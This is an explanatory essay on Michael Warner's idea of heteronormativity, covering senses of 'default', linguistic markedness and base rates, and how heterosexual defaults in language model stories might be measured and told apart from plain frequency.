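# Heterosexuality as the unmarked default in language model text: Warner's heteronormativity and how to measure it

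## What it means to call heterosexuality a default

Most people who read the sentence "My cousin dreams of being a bride soon" probably picture a woman who is going to marry a man. The word "bride" suggests the woman, but readers add the man themselves, since the sentence doesn't mention a groom and would be just as true if the cousin were marrying another woman. *QueerGen* (Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink, 2026), a study of language models, opens with this example. It shows on a small scale what the social theorist Michael Warner, in a 1991 essay, called heteronormativity, an arrangement in which heterosexuality is taken to be the general form of social life and seldom has to be named.

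Warner was writing in the first years of queer theory, a field that studies how some sexualities and genders come to count as normal. The film theorist Teresa de Lauretis had coined the field's name at a conference in February 1990, according to Miller's *Thirty Years of Queer Theory*. The field's question also applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they write love stories, wedding speeches and arithmetic problems about married couples. If the couples turn out to be mostly heterosexual, they will resemble real couples in that respect. Whether heterosexuality is also the model's default depends on which of several quite different meanings of "default" we use.

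### Frequency, presumption and standard

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics*, philosophers of language also have no consensus on what defines a default meaning. Scholars have used the term for interpretations that are common, predictable, salient or automatically retrieved, among others. Three senses of "default" matter for couples.

In the plainest sense, calling heterosexuality the default means that heterosexual couples are the most common kind. This is a claim about a base rate, which is how common something is in a stated population or body of text, and anyone with the data can check it by counting. It implies no judgement of other couples.

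"Default" can also mean what a reader assumes when a text leaves the matter open. The word for this here is presumption: filling in a heterosexual relationship that nothing in the text supplies. Logicians have a notation for such reasoning, which the Encyclopedia takes from Raymond Reiter's work of 1980:

A : B / C

A reasoner who has established A may conclude C if nothing they know rules out B. In the bride's case, A is "the cousin is going to be a bride", and B and C are both "she is marrying a man". The conclusion is provisional, so the reader drops it if the next sentence is "Her fiancée has already found a dress". The two sentences do not contradict each other.

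Language models also default to heterosexuality, sometimes despite evidence against it in the text. *ProText* (2026), a benchmark for how models handle gender in longer texts, includes a message that begins "Emma broke up with me!" and leaves the speaker's gender open. Google's Gemini rewrote it as a report about "his partner, Emma". In another passage, Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband". One of OpenAI's GPT models changed this to "her husband", making Eli a woman although the name is usually a man's. Both examples are hand-picked from a category of errors that makes up 2.2% of the data and also includes other mishandling of gender.

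The strongest claim is that heterosexuality is a normative default, the standard by which people judge other cases. Departures from a normative default need a label, a reason or extra evidence beyond what its frequency explains. Serano illustrates this asymmetry with clothes in *Prejudice and the Unmarked/Marked Mindset*. An employee who wears an unusual outfit to work gets pointed questions, and colleagues find it unreasonable to complain because the outfit seems to have invited the questions. The same questions would seem bizarre if the employee wore ordinary office clothes. Similarly, a reader who hears about the bride's fiancée might ask how the family took it, or why the writer brought it up. Rarity alone does not produce such questions, since left-handed brides are also a minority and people don't ask them to explain being left-handed.

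People tend to mix these senses. *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) summarises psychological research showing that what people consider normal, and what first comes to mind, depends partly on how common something is and partly on how good they think it is. Someone who calls marriage between a man and a woman "normal" may not know whether they mean that it is common or that it is good.

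### Marked and unmarked forms

Linguists call a term unmarked when speakers use it without comment, and marked when it carries an explicit label. "Wedding" is unmarked and "same-sex wedding" is marked; "nurse" and "male nurse" work the same way. In "lioness" the label is a suffix, and the word refers only to females, while "lion" can refer to either sex. "Wedding" can likewise refer to any wedding, but Sosto and colleagues point out that people typically take it to mean a heterosexual one.

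The extra adjective in "same-sex wedding" may prove little about a norm. Haspelmath (2006) counted twelve senses of "marked" among linguists in *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)*, and at least four of them fit the phrase: it carries an overt label, its meaning is more specific, it is rarer in texts, and the event is rarer in the world. Another sense, from Noam Chomsky's theory of how children acquire grammar, is close to presumption, because the unmarked option is the one a learner selects without evidence to the contrary. Haspelmath would rather drop the term, because in a great many cases frequency of use directly explains why one form is longer than the other. If he is right, English might well have both "wedding" and "same-sex wedding" even if everyone were indifferent to who married whom and most couples simply happened to be of different genders.

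The linguist Stephen Levinson proposed that people read simple wording as describing the stereotypical case and unusual wording as a sign that the situation is unusual, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this account, "heterosexual wedding" is a marked form too. The phrase is accurate, but a guest who used it would puzzle the hearer, who would wonder why the adjective was included.

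The more frequent form can also become the standard over time. Chandler's introduction to semiotics, hosted by Aberystwyth University, describes how the unmarked form comes to seem neutral and natural because it dominates a body of text, and readers begin to see the marked form as a deviation. This is plausible, though Chandler's own word counts suggest that word order is an unreliable indicator of which term is favoured. The favoured term is supposed to come first, as in "good/bad", but "gay/straight" was the more common order in the web pages he counted, presumably because people who write both words are mostly discussing gay life.

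### How a language model comes to write a couple

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. To write, the program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, pictures the possibilities as a tree, with the prompt at the root, a branch for each possible next token and a finished text at the end of each path. The probability of a story is the product of the probabilities along its path:

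P(story | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

For a given prompt, the model's true share of stories with a heterosexual couple is the sum of these products over every such story. The tree is too large for anyone to compute that sum, so researchers estimate it by sampling many stories and counting how many include a heterosexual couple.

A single story is almost useless for measuring how often a model writes heterosexual couples. If the probability is 0.9, one story will most likely contain such a couple, but the same is true at 0.6 or 0.99. Even ten stories would all contain one about 35% of the time at a probability of 0.9 (0.9 to the tenth power). At that probability, two hundred stories narrow the estimate to within roughly four percentage points either way. If all two hundred contain heterosexual couples, the true share of anything else is probably below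 1.5%. Sampling settings also affect the results. At a temperature of zero, the program takes the most probable token at every step, so a leaning of 55 to 45 can come out as 100 to 0.

Training sets these probabilities in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text, so the kinds of couple that appear often in the text become likely. Rios-Sialer notes that this text underrepresents or misrepresents minorities. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which can change the mix of couples in more than one way.

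The less interesting way is over-concentration, also called mode collapse, in which a model produces its most likely kinds of output more often than its training data would warrant. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When they asked it to choose A with probability 70% and B with 30%, it chose A every time, and when they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. Yet it correctly gave 70 and 30 when they asked it to describe the distribution in one call. Fine-tuning makes the problem worse. In OLMo-2, a model family with a fully public training pipeline, the average gap between requested and actual distributions grew from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.44 after the last stage of fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 (a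 perfect match) to 1.

Nobody would think GPT-4o disapproves of B. If models handle couples in the same way, heterosexual couples could go from 90% of couples in the training text to nearly all couples in the stories without a norm causing the increase. How large the effect is in fiction is a separate question, because Jang and colleagues tested short answers from fixed lists, and a story can vary in many more places.

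Fine-tuning can also shift a model toward what people endorse. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining and other repeated games. The pretrained model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. People in such games bluff and retaliate, and the fine-tuned models seem to have predicted more approved behaviour. In one-shot games, where people keep closer to the textbook solution, the fine-tuned models did better by about four to one. Predicting bargaining decisions is very different from writing about couples, and it is unclear whether the same shift would make same-sex couples more or less common in model text. Raters who value inclusion might lead a model to write more same-sex couples than its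 training text contains, while raters who find such couples surprising might lead it to write fewer.

Sivaprasad and colleagues looked for a pull of this kind inside single answers. For each of 36 quantities they asked GPT-4 for the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind, and scored how far that last number (the sample) had moved from the average toward the ideal:

score = (average − sample) × sign(average − ideal) / |average − ideal|

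For daily hours of television, at temperature zero, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.5, an ideal of 2 and a sample of 2.5, so the sample was two thirds of the way from the average to the ideal. The sample fell on the ideal side of the average for 24 of the 36 quantities. That result is weaker than it looks, because most of the samples lie between 2 and 6 whatever the question, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day. Since many of the ideals are zero, a model that always answered "about three" would often land on the ideal side by accident. A better test used an invented hobby, "glubbing". The researchers gave GPT-4 a hundred made-up weekly totals, each with a grade, so that they controlled both how common a number was and how good it was. GPT-4 reported the average accurately, but its sample still shifted toward the numbers with better grades. So a model's output can reflect how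 good something is rated, separately from how common it is, at least when the prompt gives the ratings.

### What could tell the senses apart

Studies of couples in model text use two kinds of prompt. An open prompt leaves the characters' gender and sexual orientation unspecified, as in "Write a story about two people who fall in love". Other prompts contain a marker, a word that states gender or orientation, such as "lesbian" or "heterosexual". The majority needs a marker too, because without "the heterosexual cousin", a researcher comparing "the cousin" with "the lesbian cousin" could not tell whether a difference came from naming a minority or from naming any orientation at all.

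Counts from open prompts cannot show by themselves whether a default is normative. If 95 stories in 100 contain a heterosexual couple, the model may be matching its training text, exaggerating it through over-concentration, or following a standard. Comparing the count with a base rate helps, but if the model exceeds the base rate, either of the last two explanations could still be correct. A normative default should appear as differences in how the model treats couples. For instance, the model might include a same-sex couple only when the story gives a reason for it, or two women might have to show more affection than a man and a woman before the model identifies them as partners.

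Another approach is to ask different questions about the same case. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 697 scenarios, each with two people of identical qualifications and different demographics, and asked both who was likely to do better and who should. In one hiring scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the white candidate would get the interview but chose the other candidate when asked who should get it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the two candidates alike on both questions. A model can therefore describe a disparity without recommending it, and models differ in how much they separate the two. The scores are sensitive to wording, though. Removing single trigger words from a simplified prompt shifted a model's average score by as much as 0.46, compared with a best average of 0.55 in the main test.

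A request for a love story usually doesn't specify whether the model should write the couple that is likely or the couple that ought to exist, but the model has to write one anyway. It may so often choose a man and a woman because such couples are common, because it defaults to them when the request leaves the couple unspecified, or because any other couple would need a justification.

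## Warner's account and the signs it predicts in text

Warner (1991) named heteronormativity in *Introduction*, the opening piece of a special section of the journal *Social Text* titled "Fear of a Queer Planet". The essay largely criticizes other academics who tried to explain society as a whole but usually left sexuality out or treated it as marginal. Sexuality plays no role in Anthony Giddens's *The Constitution of Society*, for example. Alberto Melucci, who studied social movements, did mention gay people, but he annoyed Warner by describing the heterosexual couple as the foundation of the family and homosexuality as one of several "parallel models" that could exist beside it.

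Warner uses the word "heteronormativity" only a few times and never formally defines it. He comes closest when he writes that much of heterosexual privilege lies in heterosexual culture's "exclusive ability to interpret itself as society". Melucci's description shows what Warner meant. A sociologist can study husbands, wives and their children and call the result a theory of the family, whereas a book about lesbian households would probably be shelved under gay studies, even if it were just as informative about families.

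In his closing paragraph, Warner refers to the "default heteronormativity of modern culture". He seems to mean both that people presume heterosexuality and that they treat it as the standard. He never asks how many couples are heterosexual, but anyone who counts couples in text has to start from that number.

### Children, old age and toleration

Part of Warner's explanation concerns children. He coined the word "repro-narrativity" for the idea that a life means more when it belongs to a story of successive generations. He uses "reprosexuality" for the way people weave together heterosexuality, having children, passing on a culture and their sense of who they are. A wedding speech that moves from the grandparents' long marriage to the grandchildren everyone is hoping for contains both ideas. A guest who will never feature in such a speech may like children, but lacks the story that the others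 use to judge how a life is going.

Warner applies this to a familiar argument, that if everyone were gay the human race would die out. He finds it so weak that he wonders how anyone believes it. It ignores gay parents and people who have sex with both men and women, and it assumes that heterosexuals have sex only to reproduce. He adds that a population would sustain itself even if people paired off without regard to gender. The arithmetic supports this, since random pairing would still bring a man and a woman together about half the time, and people have sex far more often than they have children. He suspects that the argument survives because it puts the value of reproduction beyond question.

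Warner says he has not shown how modern society is connected to the division of people into heterosexuals and homosexuals, only that the connection should be studied. His own example of China also counts against a simple version of the theory, in which hostility to gay people comes from wanting more births. The Chinese government of the time limited births under criminal penalties, yet it also punished homosexuality and subjected gay people to electroshock. Warner concludes that homophobia and population growth are linked in different ways in different countries. Reprosexuality therefore works better as a description of a common story about family life than as a cause of heteronormativity everywhere.

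His example of care for the elderly is more convincing, because it doesn't require anyone to be thinking about sexuality. He points out that if a society leaves old people to the care of their spouses and children, elderly lesbians and gay men run a disproportionate risk of neglect. In 1991 no country allowed same-sex couples to marry, so a woman who had lived with another woman for forty years had no legal spouse. An official could have planned such a system without having any opinion of gay people, just by asking who usually looks after the old and relying on those relatives to care for everyone.

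Warner thinks toleration leaves this arrangement in place. A kind nurse is welcome, but she does not supply the missing daughter. He also cites an essay in the same issue by the literary critic Eve Kosofsky Sedgwick, about what psychiatrists and psychoanalysts had written on raising children. By Warner's account, writers in this literature had come to tolerate gay adults, but none of them imagined that a child's growing up gay might be a good outcome. In this sense, people tolerate an exception after it appears, without changing what they expect beforehand.

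A chatbot could likewise congratulate every man who says he is engaged to a man, yet refer to "the bride and groom" when the next user has mentioned only a wedding. It would pass a test that looks for insults or refusals.

### The Pioneer plaque and a definition from 1998

Warner's essay grew into the introduction to a 1993 book, also called *Fear of a Queer Planet*. There he added the example of the metal plaque that the Pioneer 10 spacecraft carried for any extraterrestrials who might find it. According to Eurozine's *Sexism in space*, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Frank Drake and the artist Linda Salzman Sagan had only a few weeks to prepare the plaque. It showed directions to the solar system from nearby pulsars, a map of the planets, and a naked man and woman.

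In a blog post about misreadings of Warner, Hoppe quotes Warner's interpretation of the drawing on the plaque. The figures have no body hair, the woman has no genitals, and both have the neat hairstyles of middle-class young adults. The man stands square and the woman leans on one hip. Warner thinks anyone from the culture that produced the picture will immediately recognise a heterosexual couple, "a technological but benign Adam and Eve", although nothing on the plaque states that they are together. They could be colleagues, or one specimen of each sex, as the designers presumably intended. He takes this immediate recognition as a sign of how sure people in that culture are that "humanity and heterosexuality are synonymous".

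The designers could reply that a species with two sexes needs two figures. That explains why they drew a man and a woman, but not why viewers see a couple. Warner expects viewers to see one, but he didn't ask any. If they do, the reason may simply be that a man and a woman who stand naked side by side usually are a couple.

Berlant and Warner (2003) later defined heteronormativity in a footnote to *Sex in Public*, first published in 1998, as the "institutions, structures of understanding, and practical orientations" that make heterosexuality seem both coherent and privileged. By "coherent" they mean that people see many different practices as parts of one thing. The privilege can take several forms, which sometimes contradict one another. Heterosexuality may be "unmarked, as the basic idiom of the personal and the social", or people may mark it as a natural state or hold it up as an ideal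 or a moral achievement.

"Unmarked" is a linguistic term that Warner does not use in his 1991 essay, where he describes heteronormativity as "often invisible". He and the literary scholar Lauren Berlant adopted the term seven years later, but only for one of the forms that heterosexual privilege takes. Heteronormative text can also mark heterosexuality explicitly, as when a politician praises "natural marriage between a man and a woman". A study that looked only for unstated assumptions would therefore miss some of the most obvious cases.

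Berlant and Warner add that heteronormativity consists less of rules that someone could write down than of a "sense of rightness", which people often produce without being aware of it. This makes the concept hard to measure, since a sense of rightness is not directly visible in text. A related problem comes up in their reply to the critic Biddy Martin, who had complained that some queer theorists were afraid of ordinariness and forgot that they were average people too. Berlant and Warner answered that "average" sounds like a plain description, but that people also use the average to measure who deviates from it. If they are right, the people who write a language model's training text may already mix what is common with what is expected.

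### How it differs from homophobia and heterosexism

If the owner of a wedding venue turns two brides away because she disapproves of them, that is homophobia. If married couples get a tax allowance but the law does not let two women marry, that is heterosexism, which Blumenfeld (2014), in *Heterosexism*, defines as an overarching system of advantages for heterosexuals. If the law is equal and the owner is delighted to host the two brides, but her booking form has one box for "bride" and one for "groom", the form is an example of heteronormativity, even though nobody has been hostile or unfair on purpose.

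Heterosexism and heteronormativity overlap in practice. Blumenfeld counts omission and erasure as heterosexism, so the booking form might qualify as heterosexist too. Hoppe distinguishes the terms more sharply and regards confusing them as the standard mistake about Warner. On his reading, heterosexism means privileging heterosexual over same-sex relationships, while heteronormativity is the pressure toward one idealised kind of sexuality, which is heterosexual, monogamous, white and middle-class. Warner was less careful about the distinction. In 1991 he mentioned homophobia and heterosexism together, as themes one can read "in almost any document of our culture".

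That remark gives a reason to look at texts, but Warner was at least as interested in institutions. The longest example in *Sex in Public* is a zoning law that the New York City Council passed in October 1995 by 41 votes to 9. It banned sex shops and similar businesses from residential areas and from within 500 feet of a school, a place of worship or one another. All but 28 of an estimated 177 such businesses might have had to close. The law had the same rules for every customer and contained no sentence about heterosexuality. Berlant and Warner argued that gay men would still lose most, because they had learned to find each other and had built up a culture of safer sex in these places.

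Queer theorists have not always paid attention to institutions. In *Why "Heteronormativity" Is Not Enough*, the sociologist Jackson (2018) places the rise of the field within a wider shift among scholars from social structures to culture and representation. In 1991, Warner similarly thought that literary and film critics dominated gay studies and that it needed more social theory, although every contributor to his own special section taught in an English department. Anyone who uses him to analyse model text is therefore studying the half of his subject that he thought already got plenty of attention. Stories about old people, for example, can show who the writer expects at the bedside but not who actually comes.

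### Five signs to look for

Warner's and Berlant's work implies at least five signs that a reader could look for in text, though neither of them drew up a checklist. Some of these signs are much better evidence of a norm than others.

Warner describes presumption in the case of the plaque, where the picture leaves the relationship open and the viewer fills it in. A writer does the same when they know only that a character is married and supply a spouse of the other gender. This is weak evidence by itself, because someone with no view about how people ought to live could make the same guess from the base rate. How readily the writer gives up the guess once the text begins to suggest otherwise is more telling, as is whether the opposite guess would need the same amount of evidence.

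If heterosexuality is "unmarked", as Berlant and Warner say, text should label gay and straight characters asymmetrically. A story might introduce "Daniel, a gay dentist" and "Mark, a dentist", and mention Mark's wife a page later. The label "gay" is evidence of asymmetry if the story would never call Mark a heterosexual dentist. The word "husband" in "Daniel and his husband" is not, because "Mark and his wife" gives just as much information. Berlant and Warner think that this asymmetry cannot be reversed, because homosexuality never has the "invisible, tacit, society-founding rightness" of heterosexuality. However, a missing label does not prove a norm, because Haspelmath's point about frequency still applies.

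Warner's account also predicts that text will treat same-sex relationships as needing an explanation. Warner observes that moral rules have always told people how to be a woman or a worker, not whether to be one, but that for gay people the question has been whether to be gay at all. He writes of the pressure that comes from assuming that this group "does not or should not exist". A writer who shares that assumption, even faintly, will feel that two men in love need a reason to be in the story, such as a disapproving father or a lesson about acceptance at the end.

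Pearson (1999), in *Alien Cryptographies*, recounts how *Star Trek* fans lobbied for nearly two decades for a gay or lesbian character. The producers replied that homophobia does not exist in the future the series depicts, and that a gay character would turn homosexuality back into a problem. By that reasoning, they could show a future without homophobia only by leaving gay people out of it. Pearson calls the reasoning circular. It assumes that a gay character must make homosexuality an issue, and the producers seem not to have considered a character whose homosexuality is incidental, such as a lieutenant who has a husband.

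This sign is better evidence of a norm than presumption is, because rarity alone does not normally call for a justification. It can still mislead, since many gay people have had disapproving fathers and want to read about them. A coming-out story is not heteronormative merely because it is about coming out. Stories are more revealing when they include an explanation that the plot does not need.

Override occurs when the source text has settled, or nearly settled, that a relationship is not heterosexual, and the writer changes it. For example, a summary might turn a woman's wife into her "friend". The closest passage is in *Sex in Public*, where Berlant and Warner write that the normal model of private life works to "prevent the recognition, memory, elaboration, or institutionalization" of the nonstandard intimacies that people have every day. Base rates are a poor excuse for override, since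 the fact that most women marry men is no reason to disbelieve a text that says this one married a woman. A hurried reader may still slip into the more familiar version, so it matters whether the same reader makes as many mistakes about different-sex couples.

This passage applies less closely to same-sex couples than it seems to. Berlant and Warner were thinking mainly of attachments outside the couple, such as those between strangers or colleagues. A female couple with a mortgage is closer to the standard than many of those attachments are.

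The last sign is a general statement about "couples" or "families" that is true only of heterosexual ones. Such a statement is a small instance of what Warner describes as a culture that can interpret itself as society. Tint (2025) gives an example in *Guardrails, not Guidance*, a study of language models: "When a woman gets married, she will want her husband to be kind." In *The Trouble with Normal* (1999), Warner objects to treating one identity as though everyone shared it, or should.

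General statements ordinarily allow for exceptions. "Dogs have four legs" is true even though some dogs have three, and "Couples worry about getting pregnant too soon" may be no worse if the subject is contraception. Exceptions matter more when the text is supposed to serve everyone it describes. A guide for all engaged couples that contains one checklist for the bride and another for the groom leaves out couples with two grooms, and Warner's point is that most readers won't notice.

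### Why more same-sex couples might not satisfy Warner

In 1991 Warner criticised what he called Rainbow Theory, the hope that a fair society would be one in which every identity is visibly represented alongside the others. He allowed that there are "many worse things in the world", but he worried that people from minorities would then appear as emblems of "race", "gender" or "sexuality", and that audiences would take their presence as proof of inclusion. A gay character used this way has no role in the story except to be gay. Warner would therefore probably not be impressed if a developer found too few same-sex couples in a model's stories and adjusted the model until they made up one couple in ten.

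Warner went further in *Queer World Making*, an interview with Jagose (2000). He said that celebrating gay identity was already a way of excluding non-normative sexuality, and he called marriage "the perfect extension of that politics". Pearson applies a similar standard to *Star Trek*. She writes that a wedding between two of the male officers would certainly be gay but not necessarily queer, because the series could keep all its other assumptions about sex and family. She does see some value in a lesbian officer whom nobody on board finds remarkable, because viewers would see a future in which nobody keeps her sexuality secret or treats it as setting her apart. For Pearson, then, much depends on how the story treats the character, which a count of characters cannot show.

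Taken to its end, this argument risks counting every text as heteronormative. A model's text is heteronormative if it leaves out same-sex couples, but if it includes them as married parents, Berlant and Warner could still object that these couples have merely betrothed themselves "to the couple form". That may be a reasonable political position, since Berlant and Warner openly wanted a different world, but it is nearly untestable as a hypothesis about text because both results confirm it. The five signs are narrower, and each could turn out to be absent. They are easier to test because they take the couple for granted, which Warner did not.

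### Heterosexuals outside the norm

The political scientist Cathy Cohen raised a different difficulty, which affects how a study should choose its comparisons. In *Punks, Bulldaggers, and Welfare Queens* (1997), she accepts that practices and institutions privilege heterosexuality as fundamental and natural, but denies that all heterosexuals benefit equally. She mainly criticizes activists who divided the world into powerful straight people and powerless queer people, as the 1990 manifesto "I Hate Straights" did. She also quotes Warner's long list of what a person with a queer self-understanding must fight about, from the family to health care, and remarks that few people could find themselves in such a grandiose description.

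Cohen's evidence is historical. Many American slave codes of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries prohibited marriage between enslaved men and women, partly because a legal marriage would have limited the owner's rights over them as property. Some states banned marriage between people of different races until the Supreme Court struck down such laws in 1967. In 1965 the government official Daniel Patrick Moynihan blamed the troubles of poor Black Americans largely on families headed by women, which he described as part of a "tangle of pathology". Politicians were still attacking single mothers on welfare when she wrote. The people in all these cases were heterosexual, or the authorities took them to be, but their heterosexuality was not treated as normal.

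Cohen doesn't equate the lives of these heterosexuals with those of gay people, and she thinks heterosexuality brings some privilege even to those on the margins. She recalls that poorer women who had thought her a nice young professor expressed disgust when they learned she was a lesbian. A year later, Berlant and Warner's definition of heteronormativity accommodated her main point by allowing that some sex between men and women might not be heteronormative.

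Her argument implies that "heterosexual couple" is too broad a name for the default in text. A model's usual couple may also be married, of one race and comfortably off. If so, researchers who compare it only with two women will not know what causes any difference they find. Suppose that a model explains at length how two women came to be together. If it does the same for a Black woman and a white man, or for an unmarried couple on benefits, it is treating unfamiliar couples in general as needing explanation. If it explains only the two women, the case for a norm about sexual orientation is much stronger.

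### A word that now covers more

Since the 1990s the term "heteronormativity" has spread to fields as distant as entrepreneurship research, where Rumens (2025), in *Rethinking heteronormativity in entrepreneurship*, asks colleagues to be clearer about what they mean by it. Pollitt, Mernitz and colleagues, in *Heteronormativity in the Lives of Lesbian, Gay, Bisexual, and Queer Young People*, define it briefly as "the presumption and privileging of heterosexuality". Other researchers have broadened its meaning considerably.

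In 2019 Marchia and Sommer sorted uses of the term "heteronormativity" into four types, which Tint summarises. Heterosexist heteronormativity is the assumption that people are heterosexual. Gendered heteronormativity is the assumption of gender roles, as when someone refers to an unknown doctor as "he". Cisnormative heteronormativity is the assumption that people are cisgender, meaning that their gender matches the sex recorded at their birth. Hegemonic heteronormativity covers any other part of culture that leads to the other three. Heterosexism, which Hoppe wanted to keep separate from heteronormativity, has therefore become one type of it. Warner's original account already had some of this breadth, since his remarks on the plaque are partly about hairstyles and posture. But a sentence can now avoid one type of heteronormativity and still show another. Tint's example is "Does he have a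 husband or wife?", which allows that the man may be gay but assumes that there are only two genders.

This breadth affects experiments. Tint took pairs of Quora questions that asked the same thing in different words, and kept those containing terms such as "policewoman" and "mankind" or neutral alternatives such as "congressperson" and "partner". GPT-4o then judged which question in each pair was more heteronormative, which left 1,398 pairs. Seven language models answered both versions, and a classifier rated the emotions in their answers. All seven models showed less approval when answering the more heteronormative version, on average by about a third of a standard deviation.

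The result doesn't distinguish a reaction to gendered words such as "mankind", which assume nothing about anyone's sexuality, from a reaction to "boyfriend" where the other version had "partner". It therefore doesn't establish that the models slightly disapprove of assuming that everyone is heterosexual. To find out how models treat heterosexuality as such, a researcher would have to change only the couple and keep words such as "policewoman" the same in both versions.

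## How a statistical majority differs from a normative default

All five signs face the same objection. Most couples consist of a man and a woman, so a model's text that usually depicts such couples may only reflect how common they are. We don't accuse a novelist of promoting right-handedness because most of her characters are right-handed. If half the couples in a model's stories were same-sex, someone who learned about human life from those stories would greatly overestimate how common same-sex couples are.

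The objection becomes stronger if we treat the model as guessing. Suppose that 3% of couples are same-sex, and someone has to guess the make-up of many couples they know nothing about. If they guess "same-sex" at random 3% of the time, they will be right about 94% of the time (0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03). If they always guess "a man and a woman", they will be right 97% of the time. So a model that never wrote a same-sex couple could be guessing well without following any norm.

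But when a user asks for a love story, the model isn't guessing about a real couple. If a writer always chooses the most likely option, each story may be believable, but together the stories describe a world without left-handed people, twins or vegetarians. It makes more sense to judge fiction as a collection, and a large collection with no same-sex couples is inaccurate. The cause could still be harmless, because a model that chooses the most likely option too often would also leave those couples out. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that even an advanced model like Gemini 3.0 Pro does not reliably draw samples in the proportions a prompt asks for.

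The objection therefore works against anyone who infers "heteronormative" directly from "mostly heterosexual". It does not prove that there is no norm, because someone can hold a norm and also estimate frequencies accurately. For example, a registrar is correct to expect that most couples at her desk will be a man and a woman, but the rarity of female couples does not justify asking every one of them for an extra document.

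### Which base rate?

Anyone who calls a model accurate has to say which population it matches. Gallup's *LGBTQ+ Identification Holds at 9% in U.S.* estimates that 9% of American adults identified as LGBTQ+ in 2025. The figure was 3.5% in 2012, when Gallup first measured it, and roughly 7% between 2021 and 2023. A model trained largely on text from earlier years could match the population of those years well and still be out of date.

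Differences between age groups are larger still. WHMI, a radio station reporting on the same survey, says that 23% of adults under 30 identify as LGBTQ+, compared with 10.4% of those aged 30 to 49 and 2.3% of those aged 65 and over. Women identify as LGBTQ+ nearly twice as often as men (10.5% against 5.6%). A model that writes mainly about people in their twenties falling in love therefore has a different target from one that writes speeches for golden wedding anniversaries.

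None of these figures is a share of couples, so none can be compared directly with a count of couples in stories. The Advocate breaks the 2025 figure down into 5.3% of adults who are bisexual, 1.6% gay, 1.4% lesbian, 1.1% transgender and 0.5% something else. (These add up to more than 9%, presumably because some people are in more than one group.) People in these groups can be in different-sex couples, such as a bisexual woman with a husband or a transgender man with a wife.

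A rough estimate of this effect assumes that people of every orientation are equally likely to have a partner, and that gay men and lesbians have partners of their own gender. If everyone else has a partner of a different gender, 3% of couples are same-sex. The share rises to about 3.5% if one in ten bisexual people with a partner has one of the same gender, to about 5.7% if half do, and to less than 9% if all do. If gay and lesbian adults are less likely than others to live with a partner, the share is lower among couples who live together.

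The choice of base rate can decide what a researcher concludes. Suppose a model writes a hundred love stories and none has a same-sex couple. If the right base rate is 3%, a model that matched it would produce no same-sex couples in about one set of a hundred stories out of twenty, so the result is only mildly surprising. If the right rate is 9%, this would happen in about one set out of 12,000.

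Couples in text are yet another population. Haspelmath points out that the frequency of words often has nothing to do with the frequency of things. English speakers use "eat" far more than "go to the bathroom", although people presumably do both about equally often, and "dog" is much more common than "beetle", although there are far more beetles than dogs. What people write about depends on what they notice and find relevant. Same-sex couples might be rarer in novels than in life because publishers thought such novels wouldn't sell, and much more common in fan fiction, where many writers specialise in pairing male characters.

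Comparing the share of same-gender couples in a model's output with the share in its training text shows whether the model exaggerates what it learned. Checking whether it portrays people accurately requires a comparison with the population, because a model could match its training text exactly and still give a false picture of how many people have a partner of their own gender.

### How much frequency can explain

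Haspelmath makes the best case for explaining these patterns without a norm. People shorten the expressions they use most, and they make names for rarer things by adding words to existing ones. For example, he compares "ostrich egg" with "egg", which in practice means a hen's egg. Either English speakers once said "chicken egg" and dropped the first word when hens became common, or they made "ostrich egg" by adding a word to "egg". Both histories explain the difference in length without assuming that people think hens are better than other birds.

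If frequency is the cause, the label should move when the frequencies change, and Haspelmath gives examples of this. English has "priest" and "priestess" but "nurse" and "male nurse". In several Mayan languages of Chiapas, Mexico, *čih* meant "deer", and speakers called the sheep that Europeans brought "cotton deer". Sheep then became so important that *čih* now means "sheep" in one of these languages, while speakers of another add "wild" when they mean deer.

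Berlant and Warner, by contrast, thought that homosexuality could never have the tacit status of heterosexuality. The two views lead to different expectations about places where same-sex couples are the majority, such as a forum for lesbians planning their weddings. If Haspelmath's explanation applies, members should soon write "wedding" for their own and "straight wedding" for a brother's. Berlant and Warner could reply that a forum is not a whole society, and that members will again need a label for their own weddings when they talk to people outside the forum, such as caterers.

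Frequency can explain presumption too. Haspelmath describes how a Korean noun such as *chayk*, "book", does not specify how many books there are. Listeners assume one, because people usually mean one, and revise the assumption only if they have to. He gives a similar account of *majdy*, "human being", in Maidu, a Native American language of California. Maidu speakers ordinarily take the word to mean a Maidu person and use longer expressions for everyone else, such as *wolem majdy* for a white person.

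This looks much like Warner's reading of the Pioneer plaque, in which a picture of humanity is really a picture of a heterosexual couple. In Haspelmath's less dramatic explanation, listeners fill in the expected detail because a speaker who meant something unexpected would have mentioned it. On that view, *majdy* still means "human being", and nobody has to believe that outsiders are less human. But it still matters who counts as expected, and this rule of conversation doesn't determine that.

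Such assumptions can also become part of a word's meaning. "America" once referred to the whole landmass, but Haspelmath notes that English speakers can no longer say "I'm from America, more specifically from South America". The second half now contradicts the first. Most people see no such contradiction in "My cousin's wedding had two grooms", so for them a bride and groom are still only an assumption. For someone who insists that two men can't really have a "wedding", a bride and groom are part of the word's meaning.

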